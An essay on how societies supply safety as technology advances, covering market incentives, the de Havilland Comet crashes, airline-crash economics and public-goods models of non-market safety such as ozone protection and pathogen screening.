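# The supply of safety as technology advances: market goods, non-market goods, and the case for advancing safety and capability together

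## Safety as something a society supplies

The supply of safety is all the designs, research, practices, rules and norms that a society uses to limit harm from its technologies. It includes fire doors, the inspectors who check them, drug trials, test-ban treaties and the habit of looking both ways before crossing a road. New technology increases capability, meaning what people or the technology itself can do, for good or ill. As capability grows, people usually develop some new protection, sometimes before anyone gets hurt and often afterwards.

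In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) asked what determines whether a society produces enough protection, and whether it can produce more without halting progress. Worry about artificial intelligence prompted the essay, but the question applies equally to refrigerators and viruses. Nielsen reached the question through a puzzle.

### Two pictures of technology and risk

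Nielsen draws a rough chart of what an ordinary person or small group can do with readily available technology. One curve rises over time to show the benefits, and another falls steeply below the axis to show the destruction. Both come from a deeper understanding of nature. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. Nielsen therefore doubts that anyone can have the benefits without the destructive power.

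So far the lower curve has not gone very deep. When Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, humanity was in no danger. In *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly every intellectual task), Nielsen (2025) looks to the history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, for a hint of what someone with the same intentions could do with the tools of a later century. The cult began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with real scientific training. Its leaders ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. According to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Much of that difference was due to clumsiness,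 which better tools make up for.

Nielsen calls the extreme case a recipe for ruin, meaning a simple, cheap procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one, but Nielsen thinks people will probably find some if discovery continues under present institutions. He admits that this is an intuition he cannot fully argue for. He also suspects that whether someone shares it depends on their training, since physicists and chemists have a sense of how much power is hidden in matter and many economists do not.

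*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) offers historical evidence that is suggestive at best. It opens with Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes was inert. This is good evidence that outstanding scientists can miss a deadly possibility in nature, but much weaker evidence that something both world-ending and cheap exists and could be discovered by accident.

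Yet over the past four centuries, when technology added most to individual power, life became safer by nearly any broad measure. Nielsen relies here on Steven Pinker's history of violence, *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. In January 2024, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) contrasted lower murder rates, less disease and malnutrition, and a gradual decline in warfare with the rise in destructive power, and wrote that he did not know how to reconcile the two. By December he had a possible explanation, which was that cooperation, empathy, shared norms and institutions had also grown, and had more than made up for the added danger. On this account, the harm a person could effectively do had stayed roughly level even as tools became more powerful.

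Nielsen later posed the same idea as a thought experiment. If people in 5,000 BCE had been told that each of their descendants would one day command a thousand times as much destructive power, they would have expected widespread ruin. Instead, societies developed institutions such as the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers.

### Joining the pictures

The first picture describes destructive power with protection held constant, and the second describes the destructive power that remains after protection has reduced it, so the two don't contradict each other. Nielsen reconciles them by treating protection as a separate quantity that a society can produce more or less of.

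Suppose, with invented numbers, that the destructive power within a small group's reach grows by 3 percent a year and protection by 4 percent. If danger is the ratio of power to protection, it falls to about 38 percent of its starting level after a century. If power then grows by 6 percent a year while protection still grows by 4, danger rises nearly sevenfold over the next century. The earlier improvement was real, but it didn't guarantee that the improvement would continue. Nielsen calls his own charts intuition pumps and warns against reading them as rigorous models, and the same caution applies to this example. He sees the centuries of growing safety as an achievement that people must keep producing, whereas some enthusiasts for faster technology treat them as close to a law of history.

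Fire shows what producing it looks like. As of 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, a figure that Nielsen takes from an estimate of the total cost of fire. The money goes into resistant materials, compliance with building codes, and systems that detect a fire and bring people to put it out. Very little of this effort goes into the match. (Safety matches do exist, but they guard against a match that lights by accident. An arsonist can use one perfectly well.)

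If people must spend resources to produce safety, they can produce too little of it. Economists have two standard reasons to expect this. One is the externality, a harm or benefit that a transaction brings to people outside it. When a dry cleaner vents solvent fumes into the flat upstairs, the tenant breathes them despite having no part in the bargain between the cleaner and the customer. The other is the public good, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can withhold from those who do not pay. A flood wall protects every house behind it, so each household has a reason to let the neighbours pay for it. Nielsen accepts both ideas with reservations. He thinks "externality" brings in many economic assumptions, and that collective safety fits the model of a public good only imperfectly.

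A society can also supply too much safety. It could give safety such absolute priority that it gave up more in medicine and wealth than it gained in protection, and Nielsen names this as a danger of his own proposals.

### What counts as supply

Engineers largely agree on which activities keep people safe. In *Safety-III*, a paper on how hospitals could use aviation's safety methods, Leveson (2026) describes the activities common to most industries. Specialists work out in advance how a dangerous state could arise, and designers try to remove it. Operators train staff, maintain equipment and watch for signs that the original assumptions no longer hold. Investigators study the accidents that still happen, and regulators license people and machines and inspect them afterwards.

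Some of these efforts are better than others. For example, hospital staff can mistakenly connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medicine. In Leveson's ranking, the best remedy is to make connectors that physically do not fit each other. Next come rules and checks, which make the error rarer but still possible, and last come ways to notice and undo a wrong connection before it harms the patient. Universal connectors are cheaper, though, so someone must agree to pay more for even this small improvement in safety.

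Nielsen's list is wider than an engineer's and includes norms, institutions, a country's industrial base, and protection that nobody plans or sells. He borrows an example from the urban writer Jane Jacobs, who argued that a busy street is safe partly because passers-by notice trouble and step in.

Safety therefore depends on a thing's surroundings as well as on the thing itself. Leveson gives the example of a gun, which is as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but is safe to fire only in the desert, pointed away from oneself. Nielsen similarly describes weaponised smallpox as more or less dangerous depending on how many people are immune, how quickly a country can deliver vaccine and whether the public trusts its health authorities. Surroundings can even make a protective device threatening. Many analysts of the American "Star Wars" programme argued that a country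 protected by a missile shield would be readier to strike first because it would be safe from retaliation.

A certificate for a device is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions about where and how people will use it, and those assumptions go out of date. Leveson notes that procedures that worked against most viruses worked less well against Covid-19. Because safety depends on where and how people use a technology, a society can also make a technology safer without changing it, as it has done with fire.

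Some dangers might overwhelm any society, whatever safeguards it has. Nielsen gives the deliberately far-fetched example of a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would be never to explore the branch of science that leads to it. If such dangers exist, restraint in research is also part of the supply of safety, and perhaps the only part that would help against them.

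### By the pound or by the yard

Talk of "more" or "less" safety, or of a "supply of safety", may wrongly treat unlike things as a single quantity. Nielsen applies to his own use of the phrase a joke by the computer scientist Alan Kay, who wrote in *User Interface* (1989) that everyone seemed to want user interface but was not sure whether to order it "by the yard or by the ton". Safety raises the same problem because a vaccine, a treaty and a smoke alarm have no unit in common.

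He grants that speaking of safety in the aggregate takes some care, but replies that it shows how institutions can systematically oversupply or undersupply safety, and leads people to ask which institutions would do better. He also points to public health, where a similar approach already works. The disability-adjusted life year measures years of healthy life lost to early death or illness, with the years of illness weighted by severity. A health ministry can use it to make a crude but useful comparison between mosquito nets and heart surgery.

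The reply seems good enough for frequent and countable harms. According to Nielsen, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years, and readers can understand that figure without a theory of the ultimate unit of safety.

The aggregate is less reliable where one activity both adds and removes protection. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American media and political offices, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US army biodefence researcher whose training and access to anthrax came from work meant to protect the country. Nielsen says such work may still have averted worse attacks, but it would be a mistake to count the whole biodefence budget as safety supplied.

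A single rare catastrophe is a worse problem. One technology might kill 1,000 people every year without fail, while another carries a one-in-eight-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive. Both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, so they would look the same in a ledger that records only expected deaths. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected early to reducing risk to a single number in this way. They defined risk as a "set of triplets", each consisting of a possible event, its likelihood, and its consequences. By that definition, the two technologies carry quite different risks.

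This difference affects the supply of safety. The first technology harms people every year, which leads to lawsuits, statistics and engineering studies of what went wrong. In almost every year, the second does no harm that anyone could study, and if the disaster happens, nobody will be left to learn from it.

Philosophers call that outcome an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Castle Bravo's fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation, but it was not an existential catastrophe. In 1946, physicists had examined whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and concluded that it would not. If they had been wrong about the nitrogen, as others were about the lithium in Castle Bravo, the first thermonuclear explosion would have been an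 existential catastrophe.

The hazard rate measures this kind of danger as the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. A life insurer uses the same idea when it estimates how likely a woman who has reached seventy is to die before she turns seventy-one. If the hazard rate had been one in a thousand per year for the past four centuries, humanity would have had a 67 percent chance of surviving them. At one in ten thousand, the chance would have been 96 percent. Our survival is unsurprising at either rate, even though the first is ten times as high.

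This weakens the second of Nielsen's pictures more than he acknowledges. Falling rates of murder and disease are strong evidence about everyday harm but weak evidence about the hazard rate. Leveson makes a similar point about industry. People who see no losses tend to believe that the risk has fallen, when often only their perception of it has changed, and their overconfidence can then raise the risk. Nuclear weapons, for example, have not been used in war for 81 years, but by Nielsen's account, on at least two occasions one man's decision prevented a full-scale exchange. It seems wisest to assess the harms that show up in yearly statistics separately from the hazard rate, and to be suspicious of any argument that uses a reduction in those harms to offset a higher hazard rate.

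### Three questions about the supply

Firms produce some safety because they profit from it. Governments and volunteers produce some of what firms leave out, and the rest is not produced at all.

The supply of safety may not keep up when technology advances faster. Nielsen points out that defences against new threats often need a whole society to coordinate, so they develop only as fast as institutions can act, while discovery has no such limit and superintelligent machines might speed it up greatly. But faster progress also brings wealth and better tools, which people can use for protection.

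A society could speed up all technological development or slow all of it down. It could also hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development in 2002. Another option, which Nielsen calls coceleration, is to develop safety and capability together, on condition that safety stays sufficiently well supplied.

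## Safety that markets supply

Nielsen uses the idea of a safety loop to explain the safety that firms supply for profit. In this loop, people notice harm, someone has a reason to act, and the technology becomes safer. In a market, buyers supply the reason. When a product visibly injures people soon after they start using it, others hear of it and stop buying. Rival firms don't want to lose customers, so they find out what went wrong and design around it. For example, early refrigerators used ammonia as a coolant, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to something else.

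A firm that expects to lose customers after an accident may spend money to prevent the first one. Nielsen thinks this is why many foods and toys are safe from the first version, often with some help from regulators. Nielsen also includes early AI models, because some training methods made them both safer and easier to sell. The loop is hard to study because, where it works best, there is no accident or drop in sales to measure.

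### The Comet

Nielsen's main example is the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. He writes that three Comets crashed in the first year, sales never recovered, the aircraft was discontinued, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer jets. This account is roughly right, but some details are wrong in ways that affect how much credit the market deserves.

The Comet began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, three of the aircraft broke up in flight during the second year of service, between May 1953 and April 1954. The first crash killed 43 people in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, the second killed 35 off the island of Elba, and the third killed 21 near Naples. An Indian court blamed the storm for the Calcutta crash, and that is still the official explanation. Investigators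 established metal fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated loading, only for the Elba crash. They thought fatigue probably explained the Naples crash too, but most of that wreckage lay under 3,300 feet of water.

The Comet cruised at about twice the height of other airliners, so its cabin had to hold a pressure difference about 50 percent greater than usual. British and international rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation, but De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) gives two reasons: the company wanted a larger margin against a window or door giving way, and it believed, as the airworthiness authorities did, that a cabin that survived double pressure would not fail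 from fatigue in service.

That belief was wrong, and the test itself helped to hide the error. In 1953 de Havilland repeatedly applied normal pressure to a section of cabin that had already been through the high-pressure tests. It withstood about 16,000 applications before cracking at the corner of a window, which looked reassuring because the company planned only 10,000 flights for each Comet. But the earlier double pressure had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest, and so reduced the stress there under normal pressure. The Comets that airlines flew had never had this treatment. The Elba aircraft broke up after 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft after 900.

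De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the earlier tests might have lengthened the specimen's life, but he thought 16,000 cycles left plenty of room for error, since no Comet had then made more than about 800 flights. The court found his judgment reasonable given what engineers knew at the time, and found no one negligent.

The response to the Elba crash suggests that commercial pressure is not enough to make aircraft safe. Everyone concerned had a strong reason to find the fault, but they missed it. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets, and de Havilland made modifications "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested", including fire, engine failure and fatigue in the wing, but not fatigue in the cabin. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March 1954, and the Naples aircraft broke up 16 days later.

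The Royal Navy used underwater television cameras to recover most of the Elba aircraft from the seabed. Meanwhile the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put another Comet in a tank of water and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin failed after about 3,060 cycles, counting the 1,230 flights it had already made. Investigators used the location of the crack to decide which piece of wreckage to examine, and they found fatigue beside a window for the radio direction finder in the cabin roof.

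The British government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness after the Naples crash, so it is hard to say how many passengers or airlines would otherwise have stopped using the aircraft. An earlier crash gives a clearer sign that buyers reacted. In March 1953, a Comet crashed on take-off at Karachi during its delivery flight to Canadian Pacific Airlines, killing 11 people, and the airline cancelled its order for a second. A redesigned version, the Comet 4, entered service in 1958 and flew commercially until 1981, although sales never fully recovered.

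### What other makers changed

The Comet had a "safe-life" design. Engineers estimated how many flights a part could make without serious cracking, and the airline was to repair or replace the part before it reached that number. In the late 1950s makers of airliners adopted "fail-safe" design, which assumes that some cracks will appear early. If one part breaks, others can carry its load long enough for an inspector to find the damage. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) credits the Comet accidents and their investigation with fundamentally changing how engineers designed airliners against fatigue.

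They also mention "other experiences", and the FAA says that Boeing designed its 707 to be fail-safe but doesn't give the Comet as the reason. Rivals do seem to have had the findings while they were competing for the customers de Havilland had lost, but that isn't enough to show that the Comet's lost sales produced the new philosophy. Fail-safe structures were often heavier and more complex, and makers accepted those drawbacks.

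The US Air Force accepted the Boeing B-47 bomber after a test of its strength under steady loads. In early 1958, four B-47s failed catastrophically from fatigue within a month. The Air Force responded with a large programme of inspection, repair and fatigue testing but, as Wanhill and colleagues note, did not yet adopt the fail-safe principle that had become central to airliner design. This contrast may suggest that paying passengers made the difference, but only weakly, because bombers and airliners have different jobs and engineers had designed the B-47 years before the Comet crashes.

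Airliner makers also still had more to learn. A Boeing 707 lost part of its tail to fatigue in 1977, and a Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage in flight in 1988. Engineers learned more from each accident about how old aircraft crack.

### How much safety will a firm buy?

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why the same firm might buy a lot of safety against one danger and none against another. The model is not a result from the literature.

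Suppose a firm spends s dollars on safety for each unit it sells. With no spending, the product would do K dollars of expected harm. Spending reduces this to K/(1 + s), so the first dollar halves the harm and later dollars achieve less. Buyers see and bear only a fraction λ of the harm, and they make the firm pay for that fraction by offering a lower price or going elsewhere. We can call λ the felt share of harm. The firm then chooses s to minimise

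s + λK/(1 + s).

Each extra dollar spent on safety saves the firm about λK/(1 + s)² in lost business. The firm keeps spending until that saving falls to one dollar, which happens when 1 + s is the square root of λK. If λK is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing.

| Danger without safety spending (K) | Felt share (λ) | Safety spending (s) | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 4 | 20 |
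| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 100 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 9 | 40 |
| 400 | 1 | 19 | 20 |

With a felt share of 1, the firm spends $9 on safety, which is also the best amount for society, because a tenth dollar would prevent only 91 cents of harm. With a felt share of 0.01, even a firm whose people are no more callous than most won't spend the first dollar, because it would prevent $50 of harm but save the firm only 50 cents.

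Now suppose the product becomes more capable and K rises from 100 to 400, as it might when an airliner flies higher and faster. With λ at 0.25, the firm raises its spending from 4 to 9, but the remaining harm still doubles from 20 to 40. To hold it at 20, the firm would have to spend 19, and it will do that only if buyers feel all the harm. In general, the remaining harm is the square root of K/λ, so it stays level only if λ, the share of harm that buyers feel, grows in proportion to K, and λ can't exceed 1.

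Some of the increase in harm may be worth accepting. Even with a felt share of 1, harm rises from 10 to 20 dollars when K quadruples, because preventing the rest would cost more than it saved. The market's shortfall is the gap between what the firm does and what it would do if buyers felt all the harm. At K = 400 and λ = 0.25, closing that gap would take 10 dollars more safety spending and reduce harm by 20 dollars.

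How much the remaining harm grows also depends on the formula. Suppose that safety is easier to buy, so that each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the harm that is left, and harm is K × e^(−s). The firm now spends until the remaining harm is 1/λ, whatever K is. With λ at 0.25, the harm stays at 4 whether K is 100 or 400, and spending rises only from about 3.2 to 4.6. Spending grows proportionally less than the danger under both formulas, but the remaining harm grows only under the first. I don't know of a general reason to prefer one formula. The choice would depend on the technology and on whether engineers had already used up the cheap fixes.

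The model leaves out ignorance, which was most of the problem with the Comet. A firm that believes K is 4 when it is 100 will spend $1 on safety and leave $50 of harm, even if buyers would make it pay for all of that harm. The learning step in the loop matters as much as the lost sales because an accident can correct the mistake, but only after people have been hurt and someone has worked out why.

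### What a crash costs an airline

Economists have tried to measure the market penalty for poor safety by studying airlines after crashes. Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs, including the aircraft and claims from victims' families, but an airline can't insure against passengers choosing another carrier. If passengers avoid airlines they consider unsafe, an airline's ticket sales and share price should fall after a crash.

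Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared the number of passengers each airline carried after a crash with an estimate of how many it would have carried without the crash. They found little or no loss of demand before 1978, when the United States deregulated airline fares and routes but continued to regulate safety, and weak signs of a loss afterwards. Share prices fell by a statistically significant amount after crashes, but the loss was quite small compared with the total social cost of an accident.

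*Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, by Moses and Savage, gives the average fall in an airline's stock-market value as $4.5 million and the temporary loss of demand as about 15 percent of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. These figures are hard to reconcile. An airline saves little by flying with empty seats, so $40 million of lost revenue should reduce the company's value by more than $4.5 million. Perhaps investors expected passengers to return sooner than they did, or the demand estimate, which rests on weak evidence, is too high.

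Either way, the felt share looks low. Suppose a crash kills 100 people and we count each death as a loss of a deliberately modest $1 million. The $4.5 million fall in share value is then less than 5 percent of the harm. The true felt share is higher, because insurers pay compensation and can recover some of it by charging careless airlines more. But higher premiums do much less to change behaviour if insurers can't tell which airlines are careless.

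Averages across all crashes may also hide the cases that matter. A lightning strike on one aircraft gives most passengers no reason to avoid the airline. An article in the magazine Regulation (1987) described research that separated crashes by cause. When pilot error was to blame, the airline's shares fell by an average of 2.4 percent beyond what the wider market would predict, or $7.3 million per crash. Share prices did not react to other crashes.

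This is the best evidence here that buyers do something useful. Crashes of both kinds kill people and destroy aircraft, so the cost of the wreck can't fully explain the difference. Investors seem to have expected an airline with careless pilots to lose business or face larger legal and regulatory bills. The pattern also allows a more charitable interpretation of the small average effect, because passengers are sensible not to react to most crashes if those crashes are weak evidence of which airline is safer.

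Manufacturers appear to lose more. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that an aircraft's maker lost an average of $21.3 million in value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structural integrity. A structural fault may be in every aircraft of the same type, so it makes sense that airlines and investors would take it more seriously than one pilot's mistake.

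In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein also found large share price movements after accidents, but they attributed these to short-term trading and concluded that the losses gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety. A manager may well ignore a price drop that lasts a week. Short-term trading is a less plausible explanation for the demand results, but those results are weaker.

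All of these studies measure a penalty, but none shows that it led an airline to spend more on maintenance or training. *Fear of Flying?*, a review of the economics of airline safety, treats how the market responds to accidents and why some carriers have better safety records as separate questions.

### What a car buyer pays for

Cars allow a different kind of test, because buyers can compare models before a crash happens. An economist can compare the prices and death rates of many models, control for size, power and comfort, and estimate how much more people pay for a safer one. Suppose a model that cuts the owner's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 over the life of the car sells for an extra $300. Buyers are then paying $3 million per death avoided. If we valued avoiding a death at $10 million, the felt share for that improvement would be 0.3.

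These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to interpret. Heavy cars tend to protect their occupants, but buyers may want them because they are roomy. A model popular with cautious drivers will also have a good record whatever its design. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the harm that buyers care about, and pedestrians don't choose the cars that hit them. If half the harm from a car fell on people outside it, and buyers ignored that half, the felt share for the car as a whole would drop from 0.3 to 0.15. Aviation is an unusually favourable case for the market because nearly all the likely victims on an airliner have bought tickets.

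### Regulators and the market

Aviation is also unusually regulated. Governments license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes, so someone could reasonably object that modern airline safety is weak evidence about markets.

The history of the Comet supports much of this objection. The Minister of Supply and BOAC agreed to buy Comets before a prototype existed. De Havilland ran its long fatigue test in 1953, after regulators had drafted new requirements for repeated loading. The navy found the wreckage and a government laboratory the cause. From July 1956, British rules required makers to test fatigue on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests, which addressed the error that had misled de Havilland.

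Publication mattered too. A private firm might have paid for the tank test, but it would have had little reason to share the result with Boeing. Instead, anyone could buy the court's report for eight shillings. Knowledge of why aircraft fail is close to a public good, and competing firms would probably produce too little of it.

But regulation does not explain why de Havilland tested its cabin well beyond the legal minimum. Airliner makers were also not required at first to test a full-scale aircraft when they adopted fail-safe design. Chalk tried to divide a manufacturer's $21.3 million loss among regulation, lawsuits and the market. His analysis suggests that regulation and lawsuits can't account for all of it, though it does not attribute the largest part to the market.

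I think market penalties and public investigation are better understood as working together than as competing explanations for safety. Buyers can punish a careless firm only if they know which firm was careless, and in aviation they usually depend on public investigators to tell them. In the model, an investigation raises λ and corrects the firm's own estimate of K. The penalty for pilot error in the airline studies may therefore be a market response that public investigation made possible.

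Britain had already mixed the two in its Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements for aircraft. Manufacturers, airlines and insurers, who stood to lose money when aircraft crashed, each had four representatives among the board's 18 members. The board left most detailed inspection to the makers' staff and checked that they did it properly. During the Comet inquiry, someone proposed that the board employ all the inspectors itself or duplicate the makers' inspections. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report rejected both ideas on the grounds that the producer must remain responsible for the quality of its aircraft.

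## Safety that markets leave out

Many dangers, unlike an airliner crash, mostly hurt people who aren't customers, or hurt customers who never learn the cause, so firms lose little by ignoring these dangers. Nielsen defines non-market safety as safety that firms have no short-term commercial interest in supplying.

A safeguard counts as non-market safety if a firm that cared only about its profits over the next few years wouldn't pay for it. This is true even if a conscientious firm, a charity or a government does pay for it.

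### Neighbouring ideas

Nielsen thinks it is too simple to treat the whole problem as one of externalities, as economists often do. Added sugar, one of his examples, mostly hurts the people who eat it, but so slowly that they don't blame any one product. A firm can therefore have little reason to prevent a harm that falls entirely on its own customers. Markets also supply some safety that protects outsiders, without any help from policy. Good brakes protect pedestrians, but car makers supply them because drivers want them for their own safety.

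Non-market safety need not be a public good. A seat belt protects one person at a time, and a dealer can refuse to fit one for anyone who doesn't pay. Markets can also supply public goods, as when a shopkeeper lights a window to attract customers and also lights the pavement for everyone who walks past.

Governments sometimes supply safety that markets also supply. A city that runs a swimming pool hires lifeguards, as a private pool would. Firms, in turn, sometimes supply safety that isn't obviously in their short-term interest. Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly sell someone the DNA for a dangerous virus. Nielsen describes how members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who do roughly 80 percent of this work, voluntarily compare orders with a database of regulated pathogens. If an order matches one too closely and the customer has no permission, they refuse the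 order and report it to the police. Screening costs money and turns away customers, though it may also spare the members a scandal or a stricter law.

Firms supply some of the customs that keep people safe, and they leave out some of the engineering. An airline has good commercial reasons to teach its crews to question a captain's mistake, which is a custom. Protecting the ozone layer took new chemicals, and for years no firm had a reason to sell them. In AI, Nielsen sees a large overlap between what companies have reason to supply and technical alignment, the work of making a system do what its users and society want. Companies control their own systems far more than they control the rest of the world.

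### Where the safety loop breaks

Nielsen lists conditions that tend to interrupt the safety loop: harm to third parties, long delays, harm that is hard to see or measure, harm spread thinly over many people, harm where nobody has a property right, and damage to norms or values.

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who has written a free-market textbook, starts with a noisy bakery and adds conditions, one at a time, that make the harm harder to prevent. Customers might prefer all bakeries to be quiet, but a baker who spends nothing on reducing noise can sell cheaper bread, and one customer's choice of bakery makes no difference to the noise. The few neighbours can still bargain with the baker, accept free bread as compensation or move away. If the bakery's smoke covers the whole city, bargaining with every resident becomes impractical, but a city government can measure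 the air and set limits. If the smoke covers the world, no single government has authority over everyone who makes it. If the damage comes decades later, politicians have little reason to impose the cost today. If people can't agree whether the smoke does harm at all, even a far-sighted government may do nothing. The essay places the risk from advanced AI at this last stage.

Markets can prevent harm that is years away if someone owns the thing at risk. The same essay describes a homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years. Repairing the roof early makes sense even if the owner plans to sell this year, because buyers will pay more for a sound house. Nobody can sell the ozone layer, so no owner loses money when it thins.

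Harm spread thinly over many people can go unprevented even when everyone can see it. Suppose a factory does $10 million of damage a year, split equally among five million people, and a $1 million filter would stop it. The filter costs far less than the damage, but each victim loses only $2 a year, too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

People can fall ill from asbestos decades after breathing the fibres, and by then they may not know which product was responsible. Market pressure does even less to prevent nuclear war, because the risk lies largely outside the market and no customer can reduce it by taking their business elsewhere.

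Damage to norms may be the hardest of these harms to correct, because it can silence the complaints that would have led someone to repair it. Nielsen's examples of poorly controlled harms include technologies that violate privacy. If cameras and trackers become common enough, people may stop expecting privacy, and then they will stop complaining about its loss.

Firms that profit from a hidden harm also have a reason to keep it hidden. Nielsen says that some have deliberately spread doubt about threats such as climate change. Here commercial pressure works against safety, and anyone who wants more safety has to overcome that pressure as well as find funding.

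### Ten parties and one danger

The shortfall is easiest to calculate for a public good. As an illustration, suppose N parties, such as countries or firms, face the same danger. If they buy S units of safety in total, each party gets a benefit of 2√S, so early units help more than later ones. Each unit costs its buyer 1.

When the total amount of safety is S, a party acting alone gains 1/√S per unit from adding a little more, at a cost of 1 per unit. Buying more is worthwhile for that party only while S is below 1, so the total stops at 1 however many parties there are.

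If the parties decided together, they would count everyone's gain. A little more safety is worth N/√S per unit to the group, which equals the cost when S is N², so ten parties should buy 100 units.

At that level they gain 200 in total and pay 100, so they are 100 better off than with no safety at all. Acting alone, they gain 20 and pay 1, so they are only 19 better off. The missing safety would be worth its cost to the group. A second unit, for example, would cost 1 and bring the ten parties about 8.3 in benefits, but whoever bought it would get only 0.83 of that.

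Agreeing on the right total doesn't solve the problem, because a party can still gain by breaking its promise. Suppose each of the ten parties has promised to buy 10 units. A party that buys none reduces the total to 90, so it loses safety worth about 1.03 but saves 10. Climate treaties have had this problem. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an essay in Resources magazine written soon after the Bali climate talks of 2007, points out that Canada was then exceeding its limits under the Kyoto Protocol by over 30 percent. The protocol gave it no incentive to comply.

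The shortfall grows quickly with the number of parties. A hundred parties should buy 10,000 units in total but would still buy only 1. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* proves more generally that when identical parties' efforts add up, the total they provide voluntarily stays the same as more parties join, while the total that would be best for the group rises.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

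The result of several people's efforts isn't always the sum of those efforts. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways efforts can combine, which Varian illustrates with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the total effort of its builders or on the height of its lowest point, or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters.

The Resources essay gives a modern example of each. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of all countries' cuts in emissions. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did the worst job of vaccinating, because the virus could survive there and spread again. Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful mission, and a second adds nothing.

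With the same ten parties and the same formula, the results are as follows.

| Safety depends on | Level when parties act alone | Best level for all ten | Total cost of the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of efforts | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| The weakest effort | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The best single effort | 1 | 100 | 100 |

When safety depends on the weakest effort, no party can rely on the others to do the work. A party that does less than the rest lowers its own safety along with everyone else's, so each party does best by matching the others, up to a level of 1. That level is also best for the group, since raising the minimum by one unit takes ten units of effort. The remaining danger is that the parties expect too little of each other. If everyone expects the others to stop at 0.3, they all stop there. Varian thinks the parties will most likely settle on the highest of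 these possible levels, because they all prefer it.

This good result depends on the parties being alike. Suppose one of the ten gains only half as much from safety as the others. It will stop at 0.25, and the rest have no reason to go higher, although the best level for the group is about 0.9. Moving to that level would leave the other nine about 2.2 better off in total and the reluctant party 0.2 worse off, so the nine could compensate it and still be much better off. The smallpox campaign was similar, in that rich countries gained from eradication elsewhere because they could stop giving a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government able to help. That government fell in 1991, and according to the Resources essay, the world probably could not have eradicated smallpox afterwards.

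Varian also shows that when parties' costs differ, adding more parties makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest effort. DNA screening fits the second case, because a customer turned away by a careful company can try another. The 20 percent of synthesis done outside the consortium therefore matters more than its share suggests.

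When safety depends on the best single effort, the table shows the same shortfall as when it depends on the sum of efforts, as in Varian's model. Yet the Resources essay confidently predicts that people would pay to deflect an asteroid if they knew it would strike in 25 years. A single country would gain so much by surviving that it would cover the whole cost, and no further deflection is needed once the asteroid is set to miss. The same reasoning wouldn't show that a country would pay for a telescope to look for asteroids with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting. Each country's expected gain might be smaller than the cost, and each would prefer that another country build it.

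In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) strongly confirmed the theory's prediction that people free ride least when the weakest effort determines the outcome and most when the best effort does. They also observed that people free ride far less than the usual theory predicts, so a voluntary total of 1 is probably too low. It is less clear how far this applies to firms, because a generous firm may lose business to a rival.

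### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Refrigerants are a good test of the definition because firms had strong reasons to remove one danger from them but, for a long time, very little reason to remove the next one.

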